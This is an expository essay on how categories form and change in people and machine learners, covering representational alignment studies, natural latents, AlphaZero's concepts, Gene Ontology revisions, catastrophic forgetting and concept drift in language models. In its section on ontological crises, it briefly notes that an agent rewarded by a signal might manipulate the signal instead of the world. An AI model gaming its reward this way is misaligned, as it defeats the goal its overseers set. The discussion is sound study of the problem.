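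### Models and people

Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people in 2025 through odd-one-out choices. A model saw three of the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS, the collection that the macaques' trainers also used, and had to say which belonged least. One language model received the names of the objects and a multimodal one received pictures. From about 4.7 million choices, the researchers worked out a vector for each object, using a rule that earlier researchers had applied to people's choices:

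P(*k* is the odd one out) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ)]

If the canary is (1.5, 0), the salmon (1, 0) and the oak (0, 1.5), only the canary and salmon have a dot product above zero, and the oak is the odd one out with probability 0.69. The method allows no negative numbers in a vector and favours zeros, which tends to make each dimension readable.

The models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of which the researchers could interpret, for example as relating to animals or food. Many resembled dimensions found in people, although people relied more on visual properties. This is impressive for models that were not trained on the task. However, both sets of dimensions came from the same objects, question and fitting method, and training on what people write about animals and food greatly helps a language model arrive at similar dimensions.

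Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, also in 2025, tested whether image networks agree with people at every level of abstraction. Some triplets had two pictures of one kind of thing and one of another, some had three similar kinds, and some had three things from quite different categories. The networks did well on the first type of triplet. On the last, they chose the same picture as people in roughly 36–57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

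This need not contradict the finding that networks agree on coarse structure, because "coarse" means different things in the two findings. A network that places cars near other cars passes Koepke and colleagues' test. Its groupings may still differ from people's on which of a canary, an oak and a lorry is the odd one out, which concerns the upper levels of a taxonomy.

Muttenthaler's team then adjusted one network to imitate human choices, used it to label many new triplets, and trained other networks on those labels. Agreement on the most general triplets rose to about two thirds, and the networks also became better at learning from few examples and handling unfamiliar kinds of picture. Upper-level human categories are evidently useful, at least for tasks that people devise. But the researchers had to supply the measure of similarity, because the networks had not learned these categories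 from the pictures.

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology studies by Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They then clustered language models' vectors for the same words. The clusters matched the human categories well above chance, but a word's closeness to its category name was only weakly related to people's typicality ratings.

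They also scored both sets of categories by a cost:

cost = information + β × spread

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category provides about which item it is. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, it is 0 if all four are in one group, 1 if they form two pairs and 2 if each is in its own group. The second term, weighted by β, is the average variance of the vectors within a category. The models' clusters scored lower on the weighted sum than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are useful in context.

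The conclusion may be right, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The spread is measured in the model's own vectors, and the clustering method chooses groups to minimise that spread, so human categories would almost inevitably have a larger one. The result on typicality is more informative, though it concerns word vectors and not how models use them. Models in experiments by Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra did favour items that resembled the category when extending a new property.

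Vector length has also been a problem in comparisons with brains. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans, several of which found that larger language models predict brain activity better. In one study, researchers compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length, and the advantage of size shrank or reversed. In another, training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, brought a model close to the best match achieved with billions.

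### Learners with the same teachers

Every network in the picture–text tests learned from material that people had written, photographed or selected. For example, a photographer puts the canary in the middle of the frame, and someone else writes "canary" underneath. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data alone to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers may be steering their systems towards human-like representations by preferring designs that behave as people do.

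Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* how learners can come to agree without contact. They invented pairs of languages in which every sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels of the tree but have different rules and symbols lower down, much as an English sentence and its Polish translation express the same thought in different words. To predict the next symbol well, a network has to infer the hidden ones. Networks trained separately on the two languages therefore had similar neighbourhoods in their middle layers, and these were more similar when the languages shared more of the tree.

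This is good evidence that data produced by a hidden hierarchy can determine a learner's categories. It can't show where the hierarchy behind real pictures and captions comes from. That hierarchy might come from the way living things evolved or from people's habits in choosing what to photograph and mention, and the networks would agree in either case.

Philosophers have objected to the word "reality" in the hypothesis on related grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different kinds of data match, but finds the claim that they converge to reality obscure. It argues that "reality" in the mathematical argument is a probability distribution over events, and that representations cannot converge to it because it is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what a mental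 state refers to. If canaries nearly always appear in cages, a pattern in a network might stand for "canary" or for "canary or cage", and correlations between two networks will be the same either way. The paper suggests studying what a system does with its representations, which would also show whether a network uses a category it contains.

Data with less human selection would make a better test. Shi and colleagues mention two studies of networks that predict how atoms interact in molecules and crystals, a field where the data have no captions. A 2025 study found strong agreement between certain networks when it averaged the vectors over a whole structure. A 2026 study found almost no shared neighbours when it compared single atoms. The studies also used different data, so nobody yet knows whether their results conflict.

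### When one learner's variable must be a function of another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks what would guarantee that two learners' categories agree. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The paper asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

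Her variable must also be redundant, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work it out. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, and either portion is enough to determine it. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

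If each observation determines Alice's variable, that variable is part of what connects them. Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection, so it must contain the information in Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too if it is to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses.

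The result still holds when there are small errors. Suppose half of all photographs show birds and half show fish, and Alice gets the wrong answer from a single photograph 5% of the time. One photograph then leaves about 0.29 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, and the theorem's limit on errors in the translation depends on this remaining uncertainty.

Even so, the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals some quantity computed from X₂, and the two observations are independent given that quantity. If the observations are a bird's head and tail, either may be enough to show that the animal is a bird. But a yellow head also makes a yellow tail more likely, so "bird" does not account for the whole connection between them. Alice could add colour, age and lighting to her variable,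 but eventually she will need something that one of the two observations doesn't reveal. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the same observations, and an image network and a language model don't do this.

Where a natural latent exists, it determines what information the learners share, but not how they divide that information into categories. Suppose two photographs always have the same subject and the same photographer, and each photograph reveals both. The natural latent is then the combination of subject (animal or plant) and photographer (Ann or Ben), which has four possible values. A learner must have the information that separates animals from plants, but may still sort its pictures by photographer.

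Wentworth and Lorell think different learners usually converge on the same categories in practice, and they cite Huh and colleagues as one reason. The later tests support this view for broad groups, but not for finer distinctions between pictures and text.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal vectors, such as which side has the more valuable pieces. Shared data can't explain this overlap, but people and AlphaZero shared the rules and the aim of winning, which was apparently enough to make many of the same distinctions useful. However, the researchers looked for concepts they could already define, as Google's researchers had looked for cats.

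Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's vectors that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrated it then played better in other positions of the same kind. The concept also had to be new, which they judged by whether patterns in AlphaZero's games expressed it better than patterns in human games did.

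Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried further positions. The concepts had no names or definitions, so the grandmasters had to work out from examples what the positions had in common. All four improved, but the sample was small, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Finding a better move also does not prove that a player has formed the same category as the program.

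Although the rules of chess are the same for everyone, human players had missed, over centuries of play, distinctions that a different learner found useful. Humans could understand at least some of these distinctions, since the grandmasters were able to learn them from a few examples.

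## How categories survive new data

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts presumably kept the ones they already had. Adding to an ontology is not always so easy, because rules, records and goals may depend on the old categories. People who revise a written ontology have to find and repair whatever depends on it. A neural network adjusts its own connections when it learns something new, which may damage what it learned earlier.

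### Revising a written ontology

The Gene Ontology's maintainers publish a new version every month (*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023*), so anyone can follow how its categories change. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that they added 768 terms and retired 4,173 between November 2022 and July 2025. The retired terms made up about a tenth of the ontology. Some of them described the effects of disturbing a gene in an experiment rather than the gene's own role.

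When a term is retired, its annotations, the statements that link particular genes to it, need repair. This is simplest when the term has one clear replacement. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* gives the example of "apoptosis inhibitor activity" (apoptosis is a cell's orderly self-destruction). The ontology listed this as a molecular function, something a single molecule does, but it described a biological process. The maintainers replaced it with "negative regulation of apoptotic process", which suited all the genes attached to the old term.

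Merging two categories is similar, since the members of both go into one. The Gene Ontology's maintainers merged 752 terms in one two-year period, according to *The Gene Ontology resource*. Since 2022 they have instead retired the redundant term and recorded its replacement, so a program that finds the old identifier can look up the new one.

Splitting a category takes more work, because someone has to find out where each member belongs. Histones are proteins that DNA winds around, and cells attach chemical marks to them. The Gene Ontology used to have terms such as "methylated histone binding" for proteins that attach to a marked histone. Its maintainers replaced them with terms that distinguish proteins that write, read or erase the marks. The old terms did not record this difference, so curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

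Repairs also affect other databases. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* describes a resource that updates itself after each monthly release. Its software can handle retired and merged terms, but people have to decide where a new term applies. The same list of genes can give a biologist different results after a release, so Aleksander and colleagues ask users to state which version they used.

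The best-known recent revision was to the category of planet. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, there was good reason to count Eris as one too, and astronomers were likely to find more such bodies. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition, so the union reclassified it as a dwarf planet, which under its rules is not a kind of planet.

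A clustering program could not have settled by itself whether Pluto is a planet. If it compared the masses of bodies orbiting the Sun by ratio, the widest gap would be between Mercury and Eris, a factor of about 20, which would exclude Pluto from the planets. But the gap between Uranus and Earth is nearly as wide, at a factor of about 14. If the program used differences in mass instead, it would put Jupiter in one category and everything else in another. The gap below Mercury also disappears if moons are included, because Ganymede, Titan and the Moon lie in it. Somebody had to decide that a body's orbit matters as well as its size. Some planetary scientists, who care more about what these bodies are made of, still call Pluto a planet. Cyc could keep both definitions by putting them in different microtheories.

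### Networks that overwrite what they know

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it knew them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none of the old sums right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

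People also forget old associations when they learn new ones, but more slowly. In experiments from 1959, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a different adjective for each syllable. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

The network forgets because the same connections store everything it has learned. Suppose a network predicts whether a bird flies by adding up the strengths of its connections for "wings", "yellow" and "black". After training on canaries, the strengths for wings and yellow are 0.5 each, so it predicts 1 for a canary. For a penguin, which has wings and is black, it predicts 0.5. Training on penguins alone lowers the strengths for wings and black by 0.25 each, so the network correctly predicts 0 for a penguin, but its prediction for a canary falls to 0.75. If training alternates between canaries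 and penguins, the three strengths settle at 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and both predictions are right.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) took Rumelhart's network, which had already been trained on eight plants and animals, and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can grow, move and swim but not fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, it learned the new facts quickly, but its answers about other animals became worse. Mixing the penguin with the old facts slowed the learning but left the old knowledge almost intact.

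An animal can't count on encountering old facts again whenever it learns a new one, so it needs another source for them. The 1995 paper proposes that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once and later reinstates it in the neocortex, whose connections change a little each time. The neocortex can therefore learn about penguins gradually, while also learning about many other things. The proposal also explains why damage to the hippocampus destroys recent memories but spares old ones, which the neocortex has had time to absorb.

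Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *Complementary Learning Systems Theory Updated*, add that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. A learner that knows typical birds should therefore learn about a new kind of finch more easily than about a penguin.

Some animal evidence suggests that mixing matters outside simulations too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Relearning the 40-second delay took them as long as if they had never learned it. Rats that had first learned both delays together could switch between them rapidly. Learning when to expect food is very different from forming a category, but the networks show the same pattern.

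### Concept trees that keep count

COBWEB's descendants avoid much of this problem. In *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Barari, Lian and MacLellan (2024) tested a version called Cobweb/4V, in which each node of the tree stores the average and spread of each pixel's value across the images below it. The first batch of training images contained all the available examples of one handwritten digit and 600 of each other digit. The next nine batches omitted that digit. At the end, the tree still recognised 93.7% of new images of it, while ordinary networks recognised almost none. Networks that also retrained on 1,000 stored images from earlier batches did better at first, but they too eventually forgot the digit.

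The tree had some advantages. It stored individual images in its leaves, so it remembered far more than 1,000 examples. Its training images were also labelled with their digits, and every digit appeared in the first batch. The experiment therefore tests whether existing categories survive, not whether the tree can form an unexpected one from unlabelled data.

Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, looked for the cause. They first fixed the shape of the tree, so that it could no longer merge or split nodes and its leaves no longer stood for single images. Accuracy fell, but the tree still forgot only gradually. They then built a neural version of the tree and compared updating one path with updating many, which made no clear difference. The best explanation seemed to be the rule by which a node updates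 its average:

new average = old average + (new image − old average) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of images the node has already seen. Each image counts equally, however long ago it came. In ordinary network training, by contrast, a new example has the same influence however much came before it. Suppose an average rests on 1,000 images and 100 of a different kind arrive. Under the counting rule, the old images still determine 91% of the average. With a fixed step of 1%, their share falls to 37%.

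The neural version differed from the tree in other ways as well, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of this rule. The rule also makes a node with a long history slow to reflect a change in the category, as when winemakers began to make rosé from zinfandel grapes. French calls the general difficulty the stability–plasticity problem. A learner has to be sensitive to new input without letting it disrupt what it knows.

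### How a language model's concepts change

Researchers can compare versions of a language model saved during training. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for several versions of a model. Each dictionary entry has a separate vector for each version, and the vector's length shows how strongly that version represents the entry.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders on 32 of the many saved versions released for the Pythia family of models. Some entries were already present in the untrained network, presumably by accident, and faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same point, directions changed so much that those from before and after were nearly at right angles. They then turned slowly, and most entries lasted for more than 60% of the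 saved versions. Someone who located a concept at step 500 would therefore have to look for it again at step 2,000, but a concept located later would probably stay recognisable.

Familiar categories become detectable in the same early period. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could identify 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the output vectors of a small Pythia model. Typical accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training, and every category was detectable by step 1,000. In a larger Pythia model, the inner vectors distinguished singular from plural subjects by step 512, when the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. A model may therefore represent a distinction for some time before it can use it.

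He and colleagues also found that the share of fading entries depends on which versions one compares. In their main dictionary for one model, 24% of entries faded early. When they left out the versions from before step 256, only 0.02% did.

Concepts can also change after a model's performance has stopped improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied how three models, each with about a billion weights, learned to match verbs to their subjects. In one of them, Pythia, the entries that helped after one billion tokens (words and word pieces) of training included one for the ending "-ans", as in "vans". By four billion tokens, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". An entry for "man" mattered at one billion, hardly mattered at four billion, and mattered again at 286 billion. In OLMo, accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion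 tokens, but the inner vectors kept changing until training ended at three trillion, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, also changes concepts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines what changed inside a model fine-tuned for reasoning. About 48% of the features involved looked like ordinary language-model features and had no obvious connection with reasoning. This could mean that the training altered many ordinary concepts, or only that the model now represents them in slightly different directions.

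Researchers can find the effects of fine-tuning more easily when they know what they are looking for. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, such as a set of false facts, and isolated the directions responsible for the new behaviour. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a feature may seem to belong to only one model because of how researchers trained the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one check, in which researchers retrain the dictionary with the old model on the new data, and with the new model on the old data. A feature that appears only when both the model and the data are new probably came from the fine-tuning.

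Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, measured how much models forget. They gave invented names to 1,000 concepts such as "dog" but kept the facts about them, so that the models could not have learned them already. Similar concepts interfered with each other. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 alongside the 100 least similar. The gap was smaller in a newer model, Qwen3 4B (0.81 compared with 0.88). Shared structure could also help, as training GPT-2 Large on is-a relations first made it better at learning synonyms and antonyms.

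In another test, they taught GPT-2 Large recent facts about the world and then trained it on unrelated biographies. Its accuracy on the recent facts ended at 1.9%. Repeating some of the old material during the later training prevented much of the loss:

| Share of old concepts repeated | Accuracy, chosen at random | Accuracy, chosen by circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
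| 50% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

A concept's circuit is the part of the network that contributes most to answering questions about that concept. Yao and colleagues found that concepts with densely connected circuits were more likely to be forgotten, so they repeated those concepts first. Their remedy is essentially the one from 1995, with a better choice of what to repeat. It still requires someone to keep the old data. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and larger models may forget less.

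### Goals stated in old categories

If an agent's goal is defined in terms of a category, a change in the category can alter what the agent tries to do. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, in which case the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

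One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the room, not the signal, and manipulating the signal might be easier for the agent than changing the room.

de Blanc's proposal is to translate the new model into the old one. Both models consist of a limited number of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent then observes. A function φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second function, φ⁻¹, translates in the other direction. If T₀ and T₁ describe the effects of an action in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ describe the observations, a good translation makes

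T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ  and  A₁ ≈ A₀φ

The first condition means the agent can predict the result of an action by translating its state into the old model, predicting there, and translating back. The second means both models predict the same observations. Similar conditions apply in the other direction, and a program searches for the pair of functions that comes closest to meeting them all. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

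de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the last one. Then it discovers that there are five. The table shows the translation that the program found, with the resulting values. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, the old cell 3.

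| New cell | Old counterpart | Value if the goal was cell 4 | Value if the goal was cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. An agent that wanted cell 3 would stand next to the end, which also seems reasonable, although the old model doesn't determine whether "cell 3" meant "next to the end" or "third from the left".

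de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a limited number of states and the same actions and observations, and it would take too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck on several worse translations, and the one in the table was the best of ten attempts.

A larger difficulty is that the method uses only the structure of the two models, not the reason for the goal. Suppose someone tells an agent to protect the fish in a bay, and the agent's category of fish includes dolphins. If it later learns that dolphins are mammals, a translation that matches new states to old ones would have it go on protecting them. This is right if the person cares about the animals in the bay, but wrong if the person wants a good catch. Translation is also harder if learning can produce concepts that the old ones could not express, as Carey argued it can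 in children.

### Written categories with learned boundaries

A written category keeps its meaning until someone changes it, so it is suitable for stating a goal or sharing data. But it may not settle a case that nobody foresaw, as the traditional list of planets did not settle whether Eris was one. A learned category can extend to new cases without human help, but it may also shift while the agent's answers stay the same. In several systems designed to combine these advantages, people define the categories and the system learns from data what belongs in them.

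The Gene Ontology's maintainers use evolutionary descent to infer what genes do. If experiments show what a gene does in mice, a model of the gene's evolution can indicate whether the human version probably does the same. Experiments alone provide annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes, and adding the evolutionary models raises this to 84%. These figures count every gene that has an annotation, whether or not the annotation is right. The system saves experts work, but they still have to review the models.

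In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built a network that first describes a photograph of a bird by attributes people chose, such as wing colour, and then identifies the species from this description alone. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 82% for a similar network without the restriction. A person can correct a wrong attribute, which often corrects the species too. However, other researchers found in 2021 that the attribute scores in such networks can contain information beyond the attributes they are named after. An output named "wing colour" may therefore depend on more than the wing's colour, so a written name does not guarantee a fixed meaning.

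Wang and colleagues designed their taxonomic networks so that a tree of concepts can change from a written form to a neural one and back. The written form learns from less data, and the neural form does better when there is plenty. On pictures of clothing, for example, the written form scored 84.0% and the neural form 86.7%. Converting the written tree into a network needs only a formula, because each node's averages determine the boundary between its two branches. Converting back is harder, because the network stores the boundary but not the averages, and infinitely many pairs of averages produce the same boundary. Wang and colleagues therefore run the data through the network again and choose the averages that best match the items in each branch.
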